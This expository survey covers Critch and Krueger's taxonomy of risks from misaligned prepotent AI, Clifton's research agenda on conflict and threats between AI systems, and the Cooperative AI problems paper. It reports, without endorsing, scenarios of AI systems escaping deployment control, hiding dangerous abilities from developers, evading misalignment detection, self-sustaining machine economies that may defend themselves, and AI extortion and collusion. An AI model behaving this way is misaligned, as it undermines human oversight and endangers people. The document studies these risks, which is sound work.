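Critch and Krueger use a decision tree to sort the possible deployments of misaligned prepotent AI. They take its questions in order and stop at the first "yes".

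| Type | Question | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| **1a. Uncoordinated development** | Was there no single team primarily responsible for developing the technology? | Respected assessments of what public algorithms and hardware could do in combination |
| **1b. Unrecognised prepotence** | Did the team fail to recognise that the technology was or would become prepotent? | A rigorous theory of when AI systems become prepotent |
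| **1c. Unrecognised misalignment** | Did the team fail to recognise that it was or would become misaligned? | Reliable ways to align powerful systems and to detect misalignment, even in systems that deceive people |
| **1d. Involuntary deployment** | Did the deployment happen without the team's voluntary permission? | Ways for developers to notice and prevent harmful uses of their inventions |
| **1e. Voluntary deployment** | No further question: this type takes all remaining cases | Measures to keep misguided people from building and deploying powerful AI |

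In the report's example of uncoordinated development, Group A deploys a powerful AI system to manage an online service for developing machine-learning software. The system lacks one key cognitive ability that it would need to be prepotent. At about the same time, Group B releases an open-source algorithm. Group A's system learns about the algorithm, uses it to acquire the missing ability, and becomes prepotent. Nobody has worked on making the combination safe, so by the human fragility argument it is likely to be misaligned.

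Some members of both groups may even have seen the danger, but each group had its own reasons to continue, as countries do when they keep emitting carbon. Critch and Krueger warn that "AI pollution" could accumulate in this way, as separate releases have a combined effect that nobody planned.

One could object that Group A was primarily responsible, because it deployed a system that could extend itself with code it found online. The answer to the first question would then be "no", and the case would count as unrecognised prepotence. Critch and Krueger say only that "one could argue" that neither group was solely responsible. The tree's categories are distinct, but it can be hard to judge which one a case belongs in.

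The question about a responsible team has to come first because the later questions concern what "the developers" knew and wanted. If the creators are a loose collection of companies or countries, they may have wanted different things, and it may make no sense to ask whether the AI did what they wanted. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch says he thinks the most likely risks are mostly of this type, but that he finds them hard to define and does not know how to solve them. In 2023, he and Russell based a taxonomy on accountability.

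Unrecognised prepotence is dangerous because a team that underestimates its system will have designed its safety measures for a weaker one. The team may misjudge the system before releasing it, or fail to notice when it becomes prepotent in use. The system's behaviour might also hide its abilities. For example, developers who keep rejecting systems that show dangerous abilities may end up selecting systems that have those abilities but don't show them, and this can happen without any intention to deceive.

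In unrecognised misalignment, developers know or suspect that their system is prepotent and hope to use it to improve the world permanently, but overestimate how well they have aligned it. Critch describes this as trying to take over the world and accidentally destroying it. He thinks this scenario draws many people to the problem of aligning one system with one person.

Involuntary deployment can happen when a team studying a dangerous system releases it by mistake, when hackers or soldiers take it, or when the system acquires its own deployment as a goal and escapes. A system already in use can also become deadly without changing. If a war destroys much of humanity's capacity to cope, people may no longer be able to survive the system's impact.

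Critch and Krueger give three reasons why someone might deploy such a technology voluntarily: indifference to human survival, malice, and confusion caused by bad moral arguments, which an AI system might have produced. Their example of malice is an army or terrorist group that wrongly hopes to control the technology and threaten its enemies with it. If the group thinks its control will keep humanity alive, the example looks more like unrecognised misalignment, which comes earlier in the tree. Critch considers voluntary deployment less plausible in the short term than in the long term.

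These five types are *exhaustive*, meaning that every deployment of misaligned prepotent AI falls under one of them, even if it leads to a disaster nobody has imagined. This is because each question has only two possible answers, and voluntary deployment covers all remaining cases. However, each disaster gets only one label, no matter how many mistakes led to it. If a team recognised neither the prepotence nor the misalignment of its system, the disaster is classified under unrecognised prepotence, even if better work on alignment would have prevented it.

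### Four conditions that make disaster likelier

Critch and Krueger call the five types the first tier, one causal step from a world that humanity cannot survive. The second tier, one step further back, contains four social conditions that make first-tier events more likely. *Summary of AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, a reader's guide on the forum LessWrong, suggests calling these conditions risk factors.

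In an *unsafe development race* (type 2a), rival teams take effort away from safety to get ahead of each other. This makes all five first-tier types more likely. Hurried teams make more mistakes about what they are building, neglect security, and fail to coordinate. A military team that is losing might also deploy its technology in desperation.

*Human enfeeblement* (2c) means that people grow physically or mentally weaker because AI does so much for them. They might then mismanage dangerous technologies left by earlier generations, including those unrelated to AI. Critch and Krueger propose tracking abilities such as attention span, numeracy and working memory to detect any decline.

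*Impaired discussion* (2d) means that people cannot talk sensibly about extinction risks from AI. Too many false alarms might make the subject look ridiculous, or people might use it to signal party loyalty. Researchers might keep quiet for fear of spreading dangerous information, or dismiss the subject as science fiction. Critch and Krueger offer no technical research to address this condition and suggest that social science might help.

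The other condition is *economic displacement* (2b), in which AI systems take over so much of the economy that most people have no power to bargain for humanity's survival.

In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch calls the second tier "just the list" of four worrying conditions. They can occur together, and no series of yes-or-no questions separates them from other conditions that might matter. War is an obvious candidate for a fifth condition, since Critch and Krueger's account of involuntary deployment includes conflict that leaves humanity more vulnerable.

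### An economy without people

The economic displacement scenario begins with ordinary automation, as AI systems gradually replace workers until machines do most of the trading and consuming. Critch and Krueger consider this bleak, but not yet a threat to human survival.

The next step is the autonomous corporation, a company that runs without people. Idealistic founders might set up such companies to make finance, manufacturing or supply chains more efficient or transparent. Other autonomous companies might later take on mining, oil drilling and forestry, and sell raw materials to the earlier ones. If these companies outcompete every human institution, and some of them together can sustain and expand an economy without people, then people have nothing left to offer in trade. They can no longer influence the companies by buying from them, working for them or refusing to do either.

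Critch and Krueger argue that the machine economy as a whole could then be prepotent, an idea they trace to Alan Turing in 1951. The human fragility argument implies that its waste or resource use would probably make the Earth uninhabitable, unless the leading corporations coordinated to protect people for some reason other than what people produce. Critch says in the Future of Life Institute interview that the machines might, for example, lower the Earth's temperature by 30 degrees because supercomputers run faster in the cold.

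No one would be responsible for this economy, because no one would have decided to build it. Each founder would have set up one company for a limited purpose, which it may have served well. The companies would have the dangerous ability to grow without people only in combination, and that combination would have had no designer or safety team. Critch and Krueger therefore classify the outcome as uncoordinated development. The example also shows that the two tiers overlap, because the social condition that encourages someone to deploy a deadly technology here eventually becomes one itself.

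The weakest step is from lost trade leverage to prepotence. People with nothing to sell may still own the companies, pass laws, command armies and cut off electricity. Prepotence requires all of this to fail even if everyone agrees to act. Critch and Krueger partly fill the gap elsewhere by pointing out that shutting down an AI system may not be politically viable if it runs something like food distribution. But a population that wanted to shut the economy down might accept great hardship to do it, so the scenario needs a further stage. Either people must depend on the machines so completely that stopping them would also be fatal, or the machines must be able to defend themselves.

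Interactions among many agents can lead to catastrophe even if no AI system seeks power. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) examines the more usual argument, in which capable systems develop goals at odds with human goals and seek power to achieve them. It mentions interactions among many agents in a footnote, as a third pathway to existential risk that some scholars have pointed out, citing Critch and Krueger among others.

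### How the two classifications cross

The same kind of delegation can lead to disaster by different routes. Suppose one company runs a large fleet of AI systems, which is single/multi delegation. If the systems coordinate badly, they might together produce dangerous waste or use too much energy, which Critch and Krueger say could be unrecognised misalignment. If the systems coordinate unexpectedly well, they might become able to bargain collectively with states or powerful corporations, which could be unrecognised prepotence. Improving coordination could therefore reduce the first danger and increase the second.

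The same route can also begin from different kinds of delegation. The machine economy is multi/multi because it involves many founders and many systems. The example of Groups A and B is single/single under the counting rules for delegation, because Group A delegated to one system and Group B only published an algorithm. Yet this example is Critch and Krueger's main illustration of uncoordinated development, and someone who looked for that danger only among multi/multi cases would miss the example.

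This is why Critch and Krueger discuss several risk types under each research direction. Methods for understanding an AI system's inner workings could help developers recognise prepotence and misalignment, and inspect the software that guards against theft. Research on teaching machines to cooperate with one another could make economic displacement and enfeeblement more likely if it leaves people out.

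### What the classification leaves out

Critch and Krueger exclude catastrophes that some people survive, because they want to avoid arguing about which outcomes are bad enough to count. They also exclude futures in which humanity survives but stagnates or goes permanently wrong. They say these exclusions are not a judgement about importance, and that much of the same research should help with lesser catastrophes.

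The exclusion still leaves out some bad outcomes. If a dictator used unstoppable AI to rule the world for ever but kept everyone alive, the AI would be prepotent but not misaligned by Critch and Krueger's definition, so it would have no place in the tree. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Perry similarly said it seemed strange to draw the line at extinction when some futures are worse. Critch replied that this was why he preferred the word "unsurvivable", which doesn't imply that the survivable futures are good. The well that runs dry between two neighbours is also missing from the tree, because it threatens at most the survival of those two people.

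Critch and Krueger also leave out weapons that people develop with AI's help, such as new biological or chemical ones. This omission is harder to defend because a focus on extinction does not justify it. An AI system could help someone design a pathogen that kills everyone and still be easy to switch off. Such a system would not be prepotent, so none of the four questions would apply to it. A tree that covers every deployment of misaligned prepotent AI would therefore miss this extinction.

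## The 2020 research agenda on conflict between AI systems

Critch and Krueger's decision tree classifies risks by what the developers of a dangerous technology knew and wanted. Jesse Clifton's research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, covers a risk that can arise even if the developers made no mistake. Two capable AI systems may each serve their own *principal*, the person or institution they act for, and still end up in a conflict that leaves both principals worse off than a settlement would have. Clifton asks why this would happen and how to prevent it.

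He posted the agenda online in instalments in December 2019. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with worst-case outcomes from AI, gives January 2020 as the publication date. The Effective Altruism Foundation announced the same text as its own in *EAF Research agenda*.

Clifton uses "transformative" AI to mean AI that causes a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. This resembles the first condition for prepotence, but he doesn't require that humanity be unable to stop the change. His "cooperation failures" include destructive conflict, coercion, and mixed-motive situations that destroy value over long periods. They can also occur between people who merely use powerful AI tools.

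### Why rational parties fight

Clifton takes his account of conflict from the political scientist James Fearon. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starts from the fact that war destroys lives and resources on both sides. Both would therefore have been better off agreeing to the eventual result without fighting. An explanation of war has to show why the two sides couldn't find a bargain they both preferred, not only why a state might gain from fighting.

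In his illustration, two parties can divide $100 however they agree, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum, with a one-half chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each (half of $100, less $20), so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30. In general, if A wins with probability *p*, and fighting costs A and B the shares *a* and *b* of the prize, both prefer any split that gives A between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*, which is called the *bargaining range*. This range exists as long as the prize is divisible and neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and it widens as *a* and *b* increase.

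Now suppose the $100 is a territory, and A and B are states whose AI systems bargain for them. A's system makes one demand, and B must either accept it or go to war. The armies are evenly matched and war would cost A $20, but A doesn't know what it would cost B. The chance is three in four that it would cost B $40, which makes war worth $10 to B, and one in four that it would cost $20, which makes war worth $30. B accepts any demand that leaves it at least as well off as war would.

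| A's demand | If war costs B $40 | If war costs B $20 | A's average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **$70** | B accepts, A gets $70 | B accepts, A gets $70 | $70 |
| **$90** | B accepts, A gets $90 | War, worth $30 to A | $75 |

The larger demand is better for A on average, so a system that serves A well will make it. This leads to war one time in four, even though both sides would have been better off splitting the territory equally.

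Announcing its costs doesn't help B. If A believed whatever B said, a B facing costs of $40 would claim costs of $20 and receive $30 instead of $10. A therefore has no reason to believe the claim, even when it is true. Fearon's first explanation for war is this combination of private information and an incentive to misrepresent it. He finds it in July 1914, when Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Three days earlier, the German secretary of state had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". A state can make its warnings more believable by doing something that a less determined state would avoid, such as mobilising troops, but such actions often risk war themselves.

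States also hide their strength. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance of winning. Japan had better intelligence about both armies, and Fearon considers it unthinkable that Japan would have shared it with Russia.

Fearon's second explanation is that one side cannot commit to keeping a bargain. This can cause a war even if nobody has a secret. Suppose that A and B are evenly matched now and war would cost each of them $20, but both know that from next year B would win nine times out of ten. The winner of a war today keeps the territory for good. The territory yields $10 of its value this year and the other $90 later. War now is worth $30 to each side, so both would prefer a deal that gives A $40 in all and B $60. But next year B can simply take the remaining $90. A would not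 fight back, because a one-in-ten chance of winning $90 is worth $9 and fighting would cost $20. The most A can count on from peace is this year's $10, which is less than the $30 it expects from war, so it attacks now.

The third explanation is that some stakes are indivisible. For example, two princes can't both sit on the Spanish throne. Fearon finds this logically sound but less convincing, because the parties can usually pay each other, link the dispute to another one, or draw lots, as Mafia families have apparently done with construction contracts. Clifton also gives it less weight than the other two. In one of his examples, two countries dispute a territory and both trust a war simulator, so they run it once and give the territory to the simulated winner. With the numbers above, each side would expect $50 instead of $30.

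The simulator handles an indivisible prize well, but it brings back the other two problems, because each country has to supply honest data about its army and the loser has to accept the result. A reader of the first posted version suggested that parties who could disclose everything and divide the stakes might often not need commitments. Clifton answered with the case of a state whose rival is growing stronger, where the rival's promise is worthless even though everything is known and the stakes are divisible.

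### Five areas of research

The agenda divides the work into five areas, plus a part on strategy and governance. Under *credibility*, Clifton asks how promises between machines would differ from promises between states. B might show A the code that will control its conduct next year, so that A can check that B will hand over the $30 still due. The theory of program equilibrium, in which programs read each other's code before they act, is a starting point. But A would need a way to know that B will run the code it showed. B's system might also modify itself or build a successor that is not bound by the promise.

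A *peaceful bargaining mechanism* is a set of strategies, one for each party, that avoids destructive conflict and that each party prefers to a strategy that leads to it. The simulator is one candidate, but it needs a way to obtain the parties' secret information. A later paper, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, calls the inefficiency that private information causes "a fundamental open problem". It proposes that a party reveal what it knows on condition that the other has committed to certain terms. This would be valuable if it worked, because Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, conclude that no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace when the parties have different information about the balance of power. AI systems that could inspect each other might not have this difference in information, in which case the result would not apply to them.

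Work on *contemporary AI architectures* covers how current training methods affect the way systems treat each other. Suppose that A's developers train their system among copies of itself until it insists on an equal split, while B's developers separately train theirs to insist that the state with more people gets 60 per cent and the other 40. Both splits lie within the bargaining range of $30 to $70, and each system cooperates perfectly with its own copies. If B has more people, the two systems' demands add up to $110 when they meet. The conflict arises because the systems have learned different conventions, not because either has a secret or makes a promise that can't be trusted.

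*Humans in the loop* covers systems that people operate or oversee. Clifton wants a better understanding of *behavioural game theory*, the study of how people actually play games, in interactions between people and AI systems. A system that models B's president as a rational bargainer would predict that she accepts $31, because war is worth only $30 to her country. People often refuse offers they find insulting, even when refusing leaves them worse off, so the demand could start a war that the system's model ruled out.

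The last area, *foundations of rational agency*, includes decision theory for agents with limited computing power. Fearon's argument relies on the economist John Harsanyi's principle that fully rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate of who would win. Real systems have to stop calculating at some point, so two of them could study the same data with different shortcuts and each conclude that its own side is sure to win. Each would then value war at $80, and no division of $100 could satisfy both. Fearon sets such cases aside because they involve bounded rationality, but designers of AI systems can't. Clifton also asks how an agent should reason when its choice is correlated with another agent's but doesn't cause it, as with two copies of the same program.

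### Threats and the two uses of commitment

The Center on Long-Term Risk has a particular reason to worry about threats because it focuses on *s-risks*, which are risks of suffering on a cosmically significant scale. According to its 2021 update, *CLR's work on multi-agent systems*, the largest of these risks include cases in which an agent deliberately causes great suffering. An agent that isn't cruel might do this by carrying out a threat.

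Clifton focuses mainly on *compellent* threats, which are meant to make the target do something. Like war, carrying out such a threat harms the target and usually leaves the threatener worse off too. The threatener would therefore prefer not to carry it out, and a target who knows this may refuse to comply. The threat works much better if the threatener can make backing down impossible.

Better commitment devices can therefore help or harm. A device that lets B promise A $30 next year would prevent the war in the example above. But A could use the same device to commit its system to destroying the whole territory unless B hands over $90 worth of it. If B believes the threat, it is better off keeping $10 than ending up with nothing. B might also commit first to a threat of its own.

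If both do this before either learns of the other's commitment, they destroy the territory. Clifton compares this to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, so each has a reason to do it as early as possible. This is called a *commitment race*. Transparency might make it safer or more dangerous. A country that watches its rival closely may discover a doomsday device before it is finished, but a driver has more reason to throw out the wheel if the other driver can see it happen.

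Human law makes only some commitments binding. Courts enforce contracts, but a blackmailer typically can't ask to be locked up if he fails to carry out his threat. Clifton asks how much outcomes for society would change if people could commit themselves to anything. A reader of the agenda objected that threats can also be useful, since a legal system is largely a collection of them. The fine that would save the neighbours' well, for example, would leave both of them better off. Designers therefore can't simply forbid AI systems to make or respond to threats. They would need a rule that separates fines from extortion, which is difficult when the parties disagree about who is entitled to what.

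The agenda also proposes giving an AI system a *surrogate goal*, an idea Clifton describes as little discussed. B's designers might make their system care about the safety of a worthless statue as much as it cares about the territory. An extortionist would then threaten the statue, and if the bargaining failed, nothing of value would be lost. For this to work, the extortionist has to believe that the system cares about the statue and find the statue at least as good a target as the territory. The system must also not become more willing to give in, or extortionists will make threats they would not otherwise have made.

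### Causes of failure and numbers of parties

Critch and Krueger's taxonomy, which is based on the number of humans and AI systems, classes every version of the territorial dispute as multi/multi. Clifton separates the versions by the cause of failure, which is more useful to someone who has to choose a remedy. Inspectors might help if B has a secret. If B is about to become stronger, they would not help, because A already knows that and needs someone who can enforce the promise. The dry well is also a commitment problem, because both neighbours know all the payoffs but neither can commit to watering lightly.

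The two approaches can be combined, since the number of parties shows where a conflict of interest is possible and the cause shows why the parties fail to settle it. Clifton's scheme is less useful where the parties share a goal, as with Dana's double-booked assistants, which have nothing to bargain over. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which Clifton co-authored, treats conflict as one of three ways groups of AI systems can fail.

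### Would AI systems behave like Fearon's states?

Fearon's explanations assume rational, unified parties, and machine learning systems may be neither. Clifton concedes that such systems, including those with people in the loop, may follow a complex network of rules of thumb that a utility function would not easily capture. His agenda therefore includes research on training methods and human behaviour. This is a good defence of the agenda as a list of research topics, but it weakens the bargaining account as a classification. Fearon's three explanations don't cover a fight over a divisible prize between two systems with incompatible habits, where neither hides information nor fears that the other will break an agreement.

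In a series of posts from 2022, the Center on Long-Term Risk argues that being clever enough to find a bargain isn't sufficient for AI systems to avoid costly conflict. The territorial example supports this, because A's system calculates correctly and there is still a war one time in four. More intelligence would help only if it gave A a way to learn B's costs or B a way to prove them. The group adds that AI systems may not mind a conflict that people would consider terrible. Fearon leaves out a similar problem among humans, in which leaders enjoy the gains from a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm.

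In the same posts, the group argues that aligning each system with its principal would remove many causes of conflict, but not all. One such cause is a preference for fighting that a system picks up from its training data, which is clearly misalignment. In the example, however, A's system risks war because the gamble is in A's interest, and a better-aligned system would make the same demand.

Clifton considers whether it would be safer for one actor to dominate, since a single power would have nobody to fight. He finds this plausible at first sight but does not endorse it, partly because scholars of international relations have long disagreed about which distributions of power are most peaceful. The period before anyone achieved dominance would also be dangerous, because a rival might attack to stop another actor from growing stronger, as A does with B.

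Clifton also warns that the research could do harm. Some critics blame naive models of rationality for bad strategy in the Cold War, and a better theory of credible commitment might help extortionists as much as peacemakers. He therefore includes the dangers of the research as a topic in the agenda. He doesn't say which results, if any, researchers should withhold.

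## Open Problems in Cooperative AI

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) sets out what AI researchers could do to help people and machines take *cooperative opportunities*, which it defines as situations in which agents may be able to achieve joint gains or avoid joint losses. Clifton's agenda starts instead from a failure, in which two parties fight although both would have gained from a settlement. Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford, had helped to introduce the idea of structural risk a year earlier, and his seven co-authors worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They wrote the paper for a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. A footnote cites Critch and Krueger's report as a recent safety agenda that partly concerns cooperation.

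"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" surveys research problems and discusses harm only near the end. It defines Cooperative AI as AI research that tries to help individuals, human or machine, improve their joint welfare. It warns that without a definite central problem, the term could come to mean much the same as "trustworthy" or "beneficial" AI. The paper arranges the field along four dimensions: how far the agents' interests agree, what kind of agents they are, whose perspective the researcher takes, and where the field's boundaries lie.

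### How rare pure conflict is

Situations range from *pure common interest*, as in the basic assistance game, through mixed motives to *pure conflicting interest*, as in chess. Only pure conflict rules out cooperation. Even two drivers heading for the last parking space have some common interest, since neither wants a dented car.

Part of the evidence that pure conflict is rare comes from counting simple games. In these games, two players have two options each, which gives four possible outcomes, and each player ranks the outcomes from best to worst without ties. Each player has 24 possible rankings, so there are 24 × 24 = 576 pairs of rankings. Swapping the labels on either player's two options doesn't change the game, so every game appears four times among the 576. That leaves 144 distinct games, which Robinson and Goforth classified in 2005. The sprinkler table is one of them, since its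 scores from 1 to 4 are already rankings.

In a game of pure conflict, each player's ranking is the exact reverse of the other's. Every ranking has only one reverse, so there are only 24 such pairs, which make up 6 of the 144 games. The players agree completely in another 6. In the remaining 132, their interests partly agree and partly conflict.

Pure conflict is even rarer when there are more than two players or when side payments are possible. Among three players, two can usually gain by cooperating against the third. Side payments help because players who rank outcomes in opposite orders may not care about them equally. If one driver would lose ten seconds by giving way and another would gain two minutes, a payment from the second to the first can leave both better off.

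The arithmetic is correct, but it shows less than it may seem to because it gives every game the same weight, though some arise far more often than others. Dafoe and colleagues also think that pure conflict is relatively rare in the real world, but they present this as a belief, not a measurement. And partly shared interests don't always create a difficulty. In many of the mixed games, sensible choices already lead to an outcome that can't be improved for both players at once. The Prisoner's Dilemma, where they don't, is one of the 144 games.

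"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" also examined which kinds of interaction researchers study. It used keywords such as "chess", "social dilemma" and "coalitional" to sort papers on interactions among several agents into common interest, mixed motives and conflict, then calculated how papers in different fields divided their citations among the three groups. In papers on machine learning and on reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and reward, about 10 to 15 per cent of multi-agent citations were to work on pure conflict. The share was 2 per cent in economics papers and 4 per cent in other multi-agent research.

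They call the keyword method a rough proxy, and a share of 10 to 15 per cent means that most of the citations went elsewhere. Still, the gap between the fields is large, and it is consistent with AI's best-known successes in games, which came in backgammon, chess, Go, StarCraft and two-player poker, where one side's win is the other's loss. Researchers had a good reason to choose such games, because a player can in principle compute a strategy with a guaranteed worst case against any opponent. Some of the methods also carried over to mixed-motive games, where an algorithm developed for poker later improved play. But a system trained only on games with one winner and one loser never has a reason to make a deal.

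### Vertical and horizontal coordination

Cooperation also depends on whether the agents are people or programs. Two programs can exchange data much faster than two people, but they may use codes that people find hard to interpret, or work well only with familiar partners. Self-driving cars that performed well among other autonomous cars have struggled with human drivers, who assert themselves in small ways such as inching forward at a junction.

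*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* distinguishes two perspectives by whose welfare a researcher wants to improve. An engineer who teaches one company's car to merge takes the *individual perspective* and works out how that car should respond to the drivers around it. A city official who sets road charges takes the *planner perspective* and studies what happens when all the drivers respond to each other. Critch and Krueger's labels don't separate these two jobs, because both concern multi/multi traffic.

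Scope differs from the other dimensions because it describes the field rather than the situations the field studies. Dafoe and colleagues call a research field a bet about where productive conversations lie. They bet that AI researchers would gain from talking to the biologists, economists and political scientists who already study cooperation. The field's boundary with alignment needed the most explaining.

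*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* distinguishes two kinds of coordination. *Vertical coordination* means getting a machine agent to serve its human principal, whose wishes take priority. *Horizontal coordination* means getting two or more principals to work together when each one's preferences should count. A passenger's relation to her car's software is vertical, and her relation to the passenger in the next car is horizontal. Human drivers now handle much of the horizontal coordination by waving or flashing their headlights. As the software improves, the machines will handle more of it.

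Vertical coordination resembles single/single delegation, and horizontal coordination requires more than one stakeholder. Dana's three assistants fit neither description very well, because they must coordinate with one another but have only one principal.

If alignment succeeds, a passenger and her self-driving car have purely common interests, which is an extreme case among cooperation problems. Most alignment work tries to reach that point by changing what the machine prefers. "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" instead takes the agents' basic preferences as given. This makes the problem fairly well defined for a particular situation and set of agents, so a researcher can look for a better outcome without first deciding what the agents should want.

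This is a problem if alignment fails. Suppose the software in two cars values speed above the safety of the passengers. The two programs might cooperate well by overtaking in close formation, but whether that improves joint welfare depends on whether the programs or the passengers count as the agents. Dafoe and colleagues treat alignment as a complement to their field, with both needed to avoid outcomes that harm people. This division of labour is reasonable, but it means that better cooperation between machines benefits their owners only if somebody else has aligned the machines with them.

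### Understanding

Agents need four things to cooperate: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. The first three are mostly abilities of the agents, while institutions belong to the society around them. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* illustrates the four with small games, beginning with one in which a single missing fact can spoil the outcome.

In the version of this game in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, two researchers choose which problem to work on. The game also fits two cars of different makes that could save fuel by driving in convoy. Each car, Row or Column, takes either the motorway (C) or the coast road (D). Column's passengers want the motorway whatever Row does. Row's passengers are happy with either road as long as Column takes it too. Row's score comes first in each cell.

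| | Column chooses C | Column chooses D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row chooses C** | 1, 1 | −0.1, 0 |
| **Row chooses D** | 0, 0.5 | 1, 0 |

Column does better with C whatever Row does, scoring 1 instead of 0 if Row chooses C and 0.5 instead of 0 if Row chooses D. Row does best by matching Column, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose C, the motorway. Dafoe and colleagues correctly call this the mutual best outcome, though Row would score just as well if both took the coast road.

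Suppose Row doesn't know what Column prefers and thinks Column will choose C with probability *p*. Choosing C gives Row an average of *p* − 0.1(1 − *p*), and choosing D gives 1 − *p*. The two are equal when *p* = 1.1/2.1, or about 52 per cent, so Row should take the motorway only if *p* is higher than that. At 50 per cent, C is worth 0.45 and D is worth 0.5, so Row takes the coast road alone. Row then scores 0 and Column 0.5, when each could have had 1.

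The threshold is just above one half because being alone on the motorway is only slightly worse for Row than being alone on the coast road. If the lone motorway trip scored −2 instead of −0.1, Row would need to be 75 per cent sure. Neither side in this game is greedy or deceitful. Column would gladly reveal its preference, and Row could believe it, because Column has nothing to gain from lying. The state in Fearon's account, by contrast, can gain by overstating its readiness for war.

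Real traffic requires many such inferences. A self-driving car has to judge whether a pedestrian who is walking fast and looking at a phone has noticed the car, or whether another driver urgently needs to cross several lanes. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* uses *understanding* to include any behaviour that takes adequate account of what others will do, even if it comes from trained habit rather than deliberate reasoning.

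Researchers don't yet know how machines can learn people's preferences well enough to support cooperation. People often can't state their preferences fully and may not be fully aware of them. Watching behaviour helps, but an observer needs some prior knowledge of the person to interpret it. People also have reasons to mislead when interests conflict.

Understanding each other better can also make cooperation harder. Suppose two drivers know they will meet at the same narrow bridge exactly ten times, and each meeting is a Prisoner's Dilemma. At the tenth, neither has later meetings to consider, so both push ahead. Knowing this, neither has a reason to hold back at the ninth, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier meeting. This requires each driver to know that the other knows, through about as many levels as there are meetings. Drivers who can't follow each other's reasoning that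 far may keep taking turns.

### Communication and commitment

Knowing the other side's payoffs is not enough to coordinate if a game has two equilibria. In the *Stag Hunt*, two hunters score 1 each if both go after a stag. A hunter who goes after a stag alone scores −1.2, and one who goes after a hare scores 0 whatever the other does. Two cars deciding whether to close up into a tight convoy face a similar choice, because closing up saves fuel if both do it and is dangerous if only one does. With these scores, each car must be about 55 per cent sure that the other will close up before doing so itself. An announcement can solve the problem, because if one car signals that it is closing up and the other believes it, both do better by closing up.

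The announcement works only if the other side understands it, which requires a shared background. Dafoe and colleagues call this *common ground* and suggest that creating it between people and machines may be the hardest part. A car should recognise that a police officer's wave means "go through", and be able to show the drivers behind it why it has stopped in a narrow car park. When researchers let machines develop their own signals, the resulting languages usually lack features of human language, such as building complex meanings out of simpler parts. A cyclist may be unable to use such signals even if they work well between two cars.

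Honesty is the other open problem. If cars gave way to any vehicle that reported an emergency, every car would benefit from reporting one. One response is to rely on signals that would take too much effort or money to fake. Another is *mechanism design*, the study of rules under which telling the truth is in each party's own interest. For example, if two cars reach a junction together, the rule could be that the higher bidder goes first and pays the lower bid. A passenger who values going first at £3 then does best to bid £3. Bidding less wouldn't reduce what she pays if she wins, since that depends on the other car's bid, but it might lose her the turn. Bidding more would change the outcome only if the other bid were above £3, and she would then pay more than the turn is worth to her.

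The commitment problem, which Clifton took from Fearon, remains even when everyone has full and honest information. Suppose car A needs to cross several lanes of busy traffic, and car B's driver would make room if she knew that A would keep moving and not stay in B's lane. A's driver would promise this whether or not he meant it, so she can't rely on his promise. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* distinguishes commitments by whether one party can make them alone and by whether they depend on what others do. The sprinkler game shows why the second distinction matters. If player A commits to watering lightly whatever player B does, B waters heavily and scores 4. If A commits to watering lightly only if B does too, B scores 3 for watering lightly and 2 for watering heavily, so B waters lightly.

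One party's conditional commitment is enough here, but such commitments are hard to make because they bind a person to a pattern of behaviour rather than a single act. Many existing ones are contracts, which need everybody's consent. The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact in the United States shows how separate promises can add up to a joint one. Each participating state promises to give its electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote if enough other states do the same.

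Researchers might develop formal languages that let machines write conditional promises, and devices that make those promises credible. Tamper-proof recordings from a car's sensors could show whether A moved on as agreed. If A's reputation carried over from one encounter to the next, its driver would have something to lose by breaking a promise. Dafoe and colleagues also mention handing the decision to a trusted third party.

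### Institutions

The third party introduces *institutions*, which "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" defines as any system of beliefs, norms or rules that shapes how people interact. Driving on the right is a convention, which is stable because nobody gains by departing from it alone. Letting one car merge from each lane in turn is a norm, which other drivers enforce by honking. A congestion charge is a formal rule enforced by an authority. Institutions can change the payoffs or link one encounter to the next, as the fine for overuse of the well would have done. The paper cites Fearon's conjecture that "changing the game" in this way is the harder and more important part of cooperation.

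A navigation app could shorten the average journey by sending some drivers along a slower road to relieve a jam. But a driver who gets the slow road every Monday will switch to another app. The designer therefore needs a plan that makes the typical driver better off than if everyone chose their own route, and that gives individual drivers a reason to follow it. Payments or a rota might achieve this, provided drivers trust whoever runs the scheme.

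People could also state what they want from an institution and let a machine learning system design it. The system might find a road-charging scheme that cuts delays more than any economist's formula, but perhaps nobody could explain why one street costs more than another. Dafoe and colleagues raise the same difficulty about voting. They ask how much people value democratic procedures for their results, and how much for being simple enough to check. They think mistrust of elections in several countries suggests that simplicity matters a good deal. Residents may similarly mistrust a road charge they cannot understand.

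### When cooperation harms outsiders

Near its end, "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" turns from research problems to risks and describes three kinds of downside. First, agents may cooperate against people outside their group. Second, the skills that help agents cooperate may also help them coerce. Third, cooperation often depends on coercion and competition, so researchers may be unable to develop one without the others.

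Better cooperation can itself be a source of harm. Cryptocurrencies, hidden online markets and their reputation systems help criminals trust one another. Bidders in an auction may collude to fix prices, and economists and legal scholars have argued that pricing algorithms could lead firms to collude even without explicit communication. Greater unity within one country can endanger its rivals. Society forbids many forms of cooperation for such reasons, including sharing answers in an exam.

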